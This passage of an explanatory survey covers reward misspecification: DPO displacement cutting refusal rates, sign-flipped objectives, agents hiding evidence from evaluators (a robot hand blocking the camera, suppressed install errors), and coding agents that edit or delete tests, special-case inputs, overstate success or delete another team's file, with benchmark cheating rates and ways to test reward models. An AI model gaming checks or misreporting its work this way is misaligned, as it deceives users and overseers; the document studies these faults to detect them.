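| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none notable |

In the last row, the probability went to variants of "yes" with different spacing or capitals, which did no harm. The meaning changed when the preferred and rejected answers were similar.

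This happens because of how a language model represents words. Each word has a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the model scores the word by how well its vector matches an internal vector for the text so far. DPO pushes the internal vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. Razin and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model of training, the words whose scores rise most are those whose vectors point in that direction.

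In a one-dimensional version, Yes is at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. No minus Never is +1, which is also the position of Yes. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.85 for No, 0.10 for Never and 0.05 for Yes, and training moves the internal vector 3 units in the positive direction, the new probabilities are 0.04 for No, 0.0002 for Never and 0.96 for Yes. Training has raised No from 8.5 times as likely as Never to about 170 times as likely, as it was meant to do given the votes. In units of λ, the implied rewards are now about +3.0 for Yes, −3.0 for No and −6.0 for Never. The votes ranked No against Never but gave no information about Yes, just as the recordings of the green block gave no information about the hatch.

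The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They took two chat models that already refused most of the requests in a test collection, generated two answers to each request, and labelled refusals as better than answers that complied. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on new requests. The training had no other aim, such as making the models more helpful, that could explain the drop.

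Refusal rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs in which both answers complied, so pairs of two refusals were not the only cause. The researchers devised a score for how similar the model's internal vectors are for the two answers. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs gave comparable results, but beyond that the rate fell again. Another remedy, which adds a term that directly rewards the preferred answer, prevented the fall but raised refusals less.

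Razin and colleagues note that displacement is often harmless in ordinary training, where many good answers exist. Of the cases here, the refusal experiments come closest to showing a reversed outcome in a model trained on correct labels. They used two fairly small models and a data set full of near-identical pairs, so the size of the fall in refusals may differ in other training.

Later work has looked for remedies that don't discard most of the data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single training step also made paraphrases of the preferred answer more likely, while the probabilities of unrelated answers hardly changed. If lowering the probability of a rejected answer affects similar answers in the same way, it could also lower the probability of a preferred answer that resembles it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore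 varies how strongly training suppresses the rejected answer according to the current probabilities of both answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the form of the penalty. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still described displacement as a critical issue. It argues that similar pairs may contain useful information even where the usual objective handles them badly, which is a reason not to discard them.

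### Objectives that would be safe to negate

Sign errors are easy to make, so some people have proposed choosing objectives whose negatives are not disastrous. In *Hyperexistential separation*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues for this approach in a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. If such a machine contained an exact description V of everything people value, a small fault could make it pursue −V. The result could be worse than human extinction, because V also identifies what people would find most terrible.

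Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a fuller text of the same proposal, explains why adding a decoy W to the objective, so that the machine maximises V + W, would probably fail as a safeguard. W makes some harmless event the worst thing possible, such as the existence of a sheet of paper with a particular string of characters on it. A machine with the sign reversed would then fill the universe with these sheets. But a machine that can redesign itself would work out that only W gives anyone a reason to produce such paper, and would leave W out of its successor. Choosing an event that would happen occasionally anyway might avoid this, if W were small enough that the machine spent little effort on preventing the event. The decoy also fails if the fault reverses only V, since the machine then maximises −V + W.

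The page's preferred solution is to leave the worst outcomes out of the objective. An early AGI would have a limited task and be allowed to cause only a limited set of effects, and its trainers would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing the sign could still lead to disaster, but the reversed objective would not rank outcomes worse than death above death itself.

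Suppose the labellers in the GPT-2 example with four continuations had treated explicit text as merely not cheerful and given it a reward of 0, like ordinary text. After the sign error, explicit text would make up about 1 per cent of the output instead of 85 per cent. But with the correct sign, its share would rise from 0.001 to 0.3 per cent, because the reward would no longer discourage it more than ordinary text.

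A comment on the Arbital page raises the same difficulty for an AGI. A machine that cannot distinguish death from something worse will not choose the lesser evil when it has to, and it could not respond properly to a severely ill person who begs to die. Another commenter doubts that anyone can learn what people value without learning what they dislike, because valuing is comparative, and finding out whether someone values being free of pain requires comparing that state with pain. This objection is especially strong for rewards learned from votes, since a voter who picks the better option also identifies a worse one.

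Others have questioned whether the danger is serious enough to be worth guarding against. In forum discussions of the GPT-2 bug, some argued that a system trained from the start on a negated objective would usually learn nothing useful, or would behave so badly that its developers would switch it off. One participant put the chance that such a system would kill everyone before anybody noticed at less than one in a million. However, the GPT-2 model did learn, and its training ran to the end. In the doubters' favor, its output was offensive but far from the worst imaginable, and a machine could seek out the worst outcome only if its description of human values was accurate apart from the reversed sign.

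The argument about early detection applies only to errors present from the start of training. Some participants were more worried about a sign that flips after deployment, when the system is already competent and its developers have finished testing it.

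## Rewards that pay for hiding or disabling what is measured

A learned reward with the right sign can still fail because it is computed from evidence about the world, such as a camera image, a log or a test result. If s is the state of the world and O(s) is the evidence it produces, the reward is R̂(O(s)), so two states with the same evidence get the same reward. An agent can therefore increase its reward by improving the world or by changing the evidence.

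In the green block room, the agent can earn the absence-based reward by covering the ceiling camera with a cloth while the block stays on the floor. Bolting the hatch shut would not prevent this.

### The hand in front of the object

In the best-known real case, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray described the case in OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The hand was trained with the method of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, in which people pick the better of two short clips.

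A single camera gives little information about depth. If the object is 100 cm from the lens and the hand is on the same line of sight but 90 cm from the lens, the hand looks only 11 per cent larger than it would at the object, which few people would notice. The hand can also appear to grasp the object from many positions along that line, while a real grasp requires the right depth and working fingers.

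Fresh labels corrected the lingering agents in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, but they were not a reliable fix here. The method already collected new votes as the agent improved, but the new clips came from the same viewpoint, so voters could easily make the same mistake. The developers instead added thick white lines to the scene, which helped voters judge depth and tell a real grasp from a fake one.

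OpenAI described the hand in one sentence and a short animation, and did not publish the number of votes or the predicted rewards. A real grasp would presumably have looked at least as good to the voters as the fake one. The case is therefore clear evidence that the learned reward scored a failure as a success (a false positive), but not that the reward was reversed, which would require it to score the fake grasp higher than any real one.

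### Votes on what a person can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when people vote on incomplete evidence. In their model, the agent has full information about the state, while the person sees only observations. Let s now stand for everything that happens in an episode, and O(s) for what the person sees of it. From O(s), the person forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each course of events s′ that might have occurred. The person then judges the episode by the return to expect under that belief:

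G_obs(s) = the sum of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′) over all possible s′

The votes follow the usual voting formula, with G_obs in place of the true return G. If the state fully determines the observations, the standard method learns G_obs plus a constant from unlimited votes. The agent therefore maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over its episodes, which measures how good its behaviour looks.

The gap between appearance and reality has two parts. The overestimation error E⁺ of an episode is G_obs − G if the person thinks too well of it, and 0 otherwise. The underestimation error E⁻ is G − G_obs if the person thinks too badly of it, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over a policy's episodes, they give

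J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where J is the true expected return. Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation by comparing a policy π with a reference policy π_ref, usually the truly best one. The policy π shows deceptive inflation if

E⁺(π) > E⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).

This means the person overestimates π by more, and π looks better. The definition does not refer to intentions, so it can apply to a very simple agent.

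In one example, an agent installs software on a user's computer. It has already installed a graphics driver, and the next package is CUDA. It can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with error messages suppressed. The person evaluating the agent sees only the log. A log with no mention of CUDA could mean that the agent skipped it, or that the installation failed and the agent suppressed the error.

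To illustrate how the voter's trust affects the result, suppose an installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 4, a failed one is worth −2 if the user sees the error and −6 if not, and skipping installation is worth 0. Let p be the probability that the voter assigns to a suppressed failure when the log does not mention CUDA.

| Agent's choice | True return | Voter's estimate, p = 0.2 | Voter's estimate, p = 0.5 |
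|---|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −1.2 | −3 |
| Install, errors shown | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Install, errors suppressed | −1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

To the trusting voter, suppressing errors looks like the best choice, though it is the worst. Its overestimation error is 2.4, compared with 0 for showing errors, and its J_obs is also higher, so it meets both conditions for deceptive inflation. Once p exceeds one third, honest installation looks better. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of their own version, the agent switched from suppressing errors to showing them exactly where their theory predicted.

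The voter in this example reasons correctly but from a mistaken assumption about the agent. Someone who knew that this agent always suppressed errors would set p to 1 on seeing such a log and correctly estimate its return at −1. But voters rarely know the policy that produced a recording, and the policy changes during training.

The opposite assumption also causes trouble. In a second example, the agent must install NumPy, a package whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. A suspicious evaluator takes the silence to mean that the agent skipped the job. The agent then earns the most learned reward by printing a long log that the user would rather not have. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that a policy lowers the underestimation error but also lowers the true return.

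They proved that one of the two faults is unavoidable when no policy both looks best and is truly best. A policy that looks best then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than one that is truly best, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. The proof also covers direct preference optimisation, since that method learns from the same votes.

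The NumPy example can produce a reversed reward. In a tiny environment, Lang and colleagues simulated a voter who was 90 per cent sure that a silent log meant a successful installation. They fitted a reward model to this voter's choices and computed the best policy for it. That policy skipped NumPy altogether. Skipping earned more learned reward than either way of installing it, because skipping always leaves the log silent, whereas an attempt may print an error.

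### When knowing the voter's beliefs is enough

The standard method goes wrong partly because it assumes that voters see everything. If engineers knew the voters' belief B, they could look for a return function that explains the votes given B. Lang and colleagues proved exactly when unlimited votes would then identify the true return, up to a constant that does not affect the best policy.

Let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward for each state into a return for each possible episode, and let B be the matrix that turns those returns into the person's estimates. A change to the return is invisible in the votes if B turns it into 0 for every observation. Only changes that some reward function could produce matter. The votes therefore identify the return if and only if

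ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

where ker B is the set of invisible changes and im Γ is the set of returns that a reward function can produce. Anything else in the overlap is ambiguity that more votes cannot remove.

The CUDA example is ambiguous, unlike the NumPy example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the voter thinks the agent showed errors in 90 per cent of such cases. If both kinds of success are worth 4, the voter estimates the value of a success at 4. The estimate is also 4 if a success is worth 3 with errors shown and 13 with errors suppressed, because 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 13 = 4. With the second pair of values, suppressing errors earns 3.5 on average and showing them earns 0.5. The votes fit both pairs equally well, so a learner given the voter's exact beliefs may still train the agent to suppress errors.

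Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four settings, two for the NumPy example and two for the CUDA example. The standard method led to the wrong choice in all four. The corrected method led to the right choice in both NumPy settings, as the theory predicted, and in one CUDA setting, though the researchers attributed that success to luck. In some cases, a return function that fits the votes perfectly leads to a worse policy than the standard method does.

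If there is no ambiguity, a small error in B, the model of the voter's beliefs, causes only a small error in the corrected return. Measuring B is harder, because beliefs differ from one voter to the next and nobody has a probability for every possible state of a complicated system. The researchers suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that affect the reward. Another option is to combine many cheap votes on partial evidence with a few expensive votes on full evidence. Adding white lines to the robot hand's scene avoided the need to model anyone's beliefs, but the developers had to know what the voters were missing.

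### Empty success

Automatic checks can also count missing evidence as success. "Every test passes" is true of a test suite with no tests, because no test fails. "No fault remains" is true of an empty list of faults. Such statements, which logicians call vacuously true, make poor rewards when the agent can empty the test suite or the list of faults.

Consider a program with ten tests, three of which fail. The table compares four things an agent might do.

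| Agent's action | Tests failing | Tests passing | Share passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 7 | 70% |
| Repair the program | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Delete the three failing tests | 0 | 7 | 100% |
| Delete every test | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

A reward of 1 for having no failing tests gives the last three rows the same score, so the reward is not yet reversed. Discounting can break the tie in the wrong direction. With γ = 0.99, an agent that deletes the tests on its second step earns 0.99, while one that takes 20 steps to make a repair earns 0.83. If no repair is quicker than the deletion, the reward is reversed. Rewarding the number of passing tests favours the repair, although an agent could then add easy tests. The share of tests that pass is undefined for an empty suite, so the result depends on how the programmer handled that case.

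The gridworld network of Michaud and colleagues learned a similar rule from its training data, but in the following cases people wrote the checks by hand.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' accounts of unexpected results from programs that imitate evolution. One describes GenProg, which repairs faulty code by making random changes, keeping the versions that pass the most tests, and changing those again. In one trial, GenProg had to repair a program that sorted numbers, and the tests checked only whether the output was in order. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

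In another set of experiments, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores but were still plainly broken. One of them had deleted the text files. The scoring code gave full marks when those files were missing, so all the other candidates got full marks too.

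The two cases need different repairs. The sorting test should also have checked that the list contained the original numbers, which would have ruled out the empty list. The other score could have worked if the programs had been unable to access the files, or if the scoring code had treated a missing file as a failure. According to Lehman and colleagues, changing the score or forbidding certain actions eventually led to properly repaired programs. They do not report how many runs went wrong. Evolution tries changes at random, so a system can disable a check without understanding it.

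### Coding agents that change their tests

Coding agents are language models that edit files and run commands to complete programming tasks. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that developers often train these agents with a reward for passing a test suite. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses the term "test-oracle tampering" for changes to the standard by which a suite judges the code. An agent may weaken a test, mark it to be skipped or rewrite the expected result.

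*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures such behaviour without anyone having to judge each case. It takes programming tasks from two existing collections and changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. The one-off version changes the expected result of one test, and the conflicting version adds a test that contradicts another. Agents can edit the test files, but they are told not to, and are told to stop and report any faulty test. An agent that follows the instructions cannot pass, so every pass counts as cheating.

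On these tasks, the check is reversed in the strict sense that every policy that does what the user asked scores 0, and only a policy that violates the request can score 1. However, the researchers were testing finished models, and nobody trained an agent on these scores, so the results show what the models had already learned to do.

On 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection based on real software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76 per cent of the one-off versions. In the conflicting versions, GPT-5 cheated in 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50 per cent and o3 in 49 per cent. The models cheated less often on smaller puzzles from the LiveCodeBench collection, where GPT-5 cheated in 2.9 per cent of the one-off versions.

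The models cheated in different ways. In the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests was the main method in more than 79 per cent of the cheating by each Claude model and by the open model Qwen3-Coder. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a test's condition and added a comment to justify the change. OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods. Often they left the tests alone and wrote a special case, which is code that checks for the tested input and returns the output needed to pass. A special case exploits the fact that a test covers only a few inputs, without disabling anything.

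The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the agents cheated. When told to pass all the tests without modifying them, GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more than 85 per cent of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. A strict instruction to stop and report a faulty test reduced the rate to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, offering a formal way to stop and call for a human reduced cheating from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

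Zhong and colleagues also varied the agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests, and restoring the original files before scoring, preserved performance on those tasks. It also stopped agents from cheating by editing the tests, but they could still pass by writing code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

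### Rates for the models of 2026

Newer models have lower rates on some tests, but the improvement is uneven. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7 per cent), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8 per cent, and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7 per cent. All the passes were on one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43 per cent. The agents could write to the test file, but they cheated only by writing code that special-cased the tests, and none left an edited test behind.

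This does not show that Claude models have stopped editing tests. The earlier figures for editing came from SWE-bench tasks, which involve larger projects and which Ghosh did not use. Also, a simple special case cannot pass two conflicting tests, because no single output satisfies both.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures cheating more broadly, reporting the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It did so by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

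OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the figures for several other models. The table shows the results alongside those of the two studies of impossible tasks.

| Evaluation | Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, conflicting SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | 54% |
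| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% |
| | o3 | 49% |
| Ghosh, impossible LiveCodeBench tasks | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.7% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7% |
| Gray Swan, 25 scenarios | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

Cheating rates are comparable only within the same evaluation, because the tasks, the instructions and the definition of cheating differ between evaluations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses its own tasks, with shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. Across 13 models, cheating rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

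Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same test system. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can handle, measured by how long they take a human. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate for this model ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the attempts to cheat.

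Gui tested models on unseen problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to look up the answer instead of working it out, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut during training, in environments where it had worked. Their attempts to use it where it could not succeed are consistent with that explanation. This is a different fault from removing tests, because copying a correct fix leaves the tests intact and the program working.

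Test removal also occurs in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent that had to update a set of tests. It deleted one it had failed to convert, then told the user the conversion was complete. Zhang used a language model to grade about 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of overstated success in 1.8 per cent of the public sessions and 0.1 per cent of those from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. These figures cover all kinds of overstatement, so the share for test removal alone would be smaller.

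User reports describe further cases but cannot show how common they are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents, and an automatic classifier labelled 45 of them as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and users are more likely to post about a deleted test than about a session in which nothing went wrong.

### A reward model that reads the test report

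These cases show that capable agents will sometimes alter a check when they can, and that a passing check may then mean nothing. But people wrote the test suites and scoring rules, so the results do not show what score a learned reward model would give to a deleted test or a covered camera.

That score would be harder to predict than the output of a written check. A programmer can read the scoring code to find out what happens when a file is missing. A reward model's score depends on its training and could be low. Most of the robot reward models that received images of a drawer from a badly placed wrist camera did not give credit for a success that the images didn't show. More evidence does not guarantee a correct score either, since the robots that learned to open the wrong drawer hid nothing.

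A hypothetical reward model for coding agents shows how the two problems could combine. Suppose people compare coding sessions but see only the number of failing tests at the end. A real repair is worth 1, deleting the failing tests is worth −1, and an honest failure is worth 0. The best repair policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time and reports its failures honestly. When voters see a report of no failing tests, they are 90 per cent sure that the repair is real, so their estimate is

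0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

An agent that always deletes the failing tests earns a learned return of 0.8, and the best honest agent earns 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Their true returns are −1 and 0.6. The voters have given the agent a reversed reward, although they would all condemn the deletion if they knew about it. Deletion earns a higher learned return as long as the voters think a clean report is probably real.

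Adding the number of tests that ran to the report would help in the same way that the white lines helped with the robot hand. Voters could then tell a report of seven tests with no failures from a report of ten with no failures. The count would not expose code that treats the tested inputs as special cases, because all ten tests would still run and pass. To catch that, voters would need to see the code or the results of tests on other inputs.

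## Testing the reward function before an agent is trained on it

Engineers can look for these faults in a learned reward before they train an agent on it. They usually check its accuracy on held-out data, which are recordings not used to train the reward. Lee and colleagues found that this accuracy can be a good guide. In three simulated robot tasks, they saved a reward model at several stages of its training and trained robots on each version. The versions that graded held-out attempts more accurately produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83.

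Held-out recordings usually come from the same source as the training data, so an absence-based reward can score almost perfectly on both. To test for reversal, engineers have to make inputs that the recordings lack.

### Five versions of one scene

A simple test needs only one scene and the reward function. An engineer prepares five versions of the scene and records the reward for each. These are the five versions for the green block room.

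| Version | What the camera records | True reward | Absence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | The robot has just driven onto the block | 1 | 1 |
| Untouched | The block is in view and the robot is elsewhere | 0 | 0 |
| Removed | The robot is elsewhere and there is no block | 0 | 1 |
| Covered | The image is dark, because a cloth hides the lens | 0 | 1 |
| Duplicated | There are two blocks and the robot has just driven onto one | 1 | 0 |

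A sound reward puts them in this order:

reached ≈ duplicated > untouched ≥ removed and covered

The version with the block removed must not score higher than the untouched one, because the robot can no longer reach the block. A dark image contains no evidence of success, and if it scored higher than the untouched scene, the agent could gain reward by covering the lens. The version with two blocks applies only if reaching either one counts as success.

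Each violation of the order points to a mechanism.

| Violation | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|
| Removed scores about as high as reached | An absence-based reward |
| Duplicated scores far below reached | An absence-based reward that falls with each block still in view |
| Covered scores high but removed does not | A dead sensor counts as success |
| Untouched scores above reached | Finishing costs, or the whole reward has the wrong sign |

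The gridworld reward network of Michaud and colleagues failed when the goal was removed or duplicated. If a reward function scores an untouched goal above a reached one, and it also gives partial credit, the engineer can compare its scores for two unfinished attempts, one known to be better than the other. A sign error would make the worse attempt score higher, while a penalty for finishing would leave the two in the correct order.

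A reward function can pass a test of every individual step and still favour not finishing. Suppose the version with the goal reached scores 1, the untouched version scores 0.3, and success ends the episode. The scores are in the right order, but with γ = 0.99 and no time limit, waiting forever gives a discounted return of 0.3 / (1 − 0.99) = 30, compared with 1 for finishing immediately.

The engineer can also mistake a good reward for a bad one, because potential shaping can make its scores on single steps look perverse. The engineer should therefore edit whole attempts as well and compare their returns. If the block vanishes in an edited attempt, the attempt should include both the step on which it vanishes and the later steps in the empty room, since a reward that takes images from before and after each step may score the vanishing step differently from the later ones.

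The removed version also has to fit the task. For the robot that collects litter, this version should show litter that is no longer on the path but is not in the bag.

### Edits that change only one thing

An edited image can give a misleading result if the editing itself changes the score. Research on driving models and image-description models has produced precautions that apply equally to reward models. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) excludes an edited road scene if it still contains a clue to the missing object, such as the red glare of an erased vehicle's tail lights. In the green block room, the block's shadow would be such a clue. *What Do They See?* (2026) fills the erased area with realistic scenery, because a blurred or blacked-out patch might change a model's output simply by being unlike the images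 the model trained on.

A control edit shows how much of a change comes from the editing program. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), the same editor processed 500 images twice, once to remove an object and once with an instruction to preserve everything. Removing the object shifted the model's answer probabilities by 0.096 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This was only 0.061 more than the control edit shifted them, so over a third of the shift was not due to the object's removal. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the shift was 0.138, of which only 0.060 was due to the removal.

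Another safeguard is to repeat the test with a different editing program. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) remade 1,306 edited scenes with a program of a different design, and its main result held.

Engineers can also stage a scene and photograph it. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) used a similar test, with 20 images of a robot that had to open a faucet. The robot had succeeded in ten of them, and in the other ten its arm was in almost the same position but the faucet was untouched. This test is stricter than the untouched scene, because a reward that had learned to recognise the arm's pose would fail it. A vision-language model judged the images much more accurately when its prompt included the first frame and the success frame from an expert's attempt.

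Some developers now write the reward model's instructions to guard against the removal of required objects. The prompt in *D&A* (2026) requires 0 per cent progress on every frame if all the required objects are absent. Scoring a version with all of them removed would show whether a model follows this rule. The rule doesn't cover partial removal, so an engineer should also remove the objects one at a time.

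### What maps add

A real scene contains too many details to edit one by one. Gradient maps and occlusion maps both help engineers choose which ones to edit. Occlusion maps, made by blurring one region at a time as in the Atari tests, suit large images better than gradient maps because the relevant features usually cover many neighbouring pixels.

Michaud and colleagues describe these methods as conservative, because they flag major differences but also many irrelevant ones. The reason is that a map measures changes in the reward's output, whereas behaviour depends on how returns compare. Suppose a reward R gains a shaping term based on the brightness Φ of a lamp in the corner, with Φ set to 0 when the episode ends. For a lamp pixel x in the image after the step, the derivative of the new reward is

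∂R/∂x + γ ∂Φ/∂x.

The lamp shows up on the map even if R does not depend on it. An engineer might spend a day investigating the lamp, although the shaping term does not change the optimal policy.

A saliency map can also miss a serious fault. Suppose a reward function gives 1 if the image contains no green and 0 otherwise. Making one pixel slightly brighter or darker almost never changes that output, so the gradient is 0 nearly everywhere and the map is blank. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods do not always reveal problems and could create a false sense of security.

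### Simplifying a reward before displaying it

The method of Jenner and Gleave reduces the number of harmless differences by removing shaping first. It looks for the potential Φ that minimises the average of

f(r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))

over a sample of steps. To make most rewards close to 0, they set f(x) to |x| or log(1 + |x|). Another version penalises differences between consecutive rewards, which gives a smooth curve. The method needs only the reward's outputs, so it works with any kind of reward model.

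In the earlier shaping example, a step towards the green block earned −1.14 and a step away earned +0.84. The search should find the opposite potential. The display would then show 0 for both steps and 1 for arrival.

The method could also make a reversed reward easier to recognise. Suppose there is no time limit, γ is 0.99, and the absence rule gives 1 on every step after the block falls through the hatch. If Φ is 100 in the empty room and 0 elsewhere, each later step shows

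1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0

and the step on which the robot presses the button shows

1 + 0.99 × 100 − 0 = 100.

The display then shows 100 at the button and 1 at the block. With the logarithmic cost, the search should favour this version if few of the sampled steps are button presses.

Such a clear picture may be hard to get from a real learned reward, because the ones Jenner and Gleave tested remained noisy. They could display every possible step only in a small gridworld. For a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, they instead plotted the reward along an expert's attempts. That kind of plot would not show the reward for pressing the hatch button, because an expert never presses it.

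### Measuring the distance to a trusted reward

If engineers have a trusted reward, they can measure how far a learned one is from it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the EPIC distance, which measures this without training an agent. It compares the two rewards on transitions drawn from a chosen distribution, called the coverage distribution. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the next state.

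The calculation begins by removing potential shaping. Each reward R becomes

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over a random action A and two independent random states S and S′. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term and subtracts the same amount from the average, so it cancels. The distance is then

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards. Correlation ignores positive scaling and constant shifts. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes, even if their numbers differ. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71.

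A negated reward is as far away as possible. The adjustment uses only sums and averages, so C(−R) = −C(R). The correlation between C(R) and −C(R) is −1, which gives

D = √((1 + 1) / 2) = 1.

An absence-based reward can be much harder to detect, because the distance depends on which transitions the engineer includes. Suppose there are ten transitions, one of them a success, and the shaping correction is left out for simplicity. The true reward and the absence rule both give 1 for the success and 0 for the other nine, so their correlation is 1 and their distance is 0. Adding two transitions in which someone has removed the block raises the distance, because the absence rule gives 1 for each and the true reward gives 0.

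| Transition | Number | True reward | Absence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Success | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block removed | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The correlation falls to about 0.52 and the distance rises to about 0.49. Mixing the same two removals with 1,000 successes and 9,000 ordinary steps gives a correlation of 0.999 and a distance of 0.02. The learned reward is the same function in all three cases, so a small distance cannot rule out reversal. Engineers should check the removed transitions separately as well as including them in the average.

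To demonstrate the problem, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to defeat such measures. In a simulated maze, Mirage matches the true reward almost everywhere but gives more reward near a distant spot than at the goal. They compared it with four learned rewards, using transitions from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. An agent trained on the true reward got a return of −5.19, where returns closer to 0 are better.

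| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Agent's true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a smaller distance produced better agents, whichever transitions the researchers used. Mirage had a smaller distance than all four on the random transitions and on the expert transitions, but its agent was nearly the worst. Its distance was larger on the mixture because the expert often got around the wall and the random policy then wandered away from the goal.

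Gleave and colleagues also proved a bound on the true return that an agent can lose by following the other reward's optimal policy:

loss ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K measures coverage. K must be large enough that no transition is more than K times as common under either optimal policy as in the coverage distribution. If the distribution omits the button press and the learned reward's optimal policy includes it, no such K exists and the theorem gives no guarantee. Even with good coverage, the bound is loose. At γ = 0.99, the factor 16 / (1 − γ) is already 1,600.

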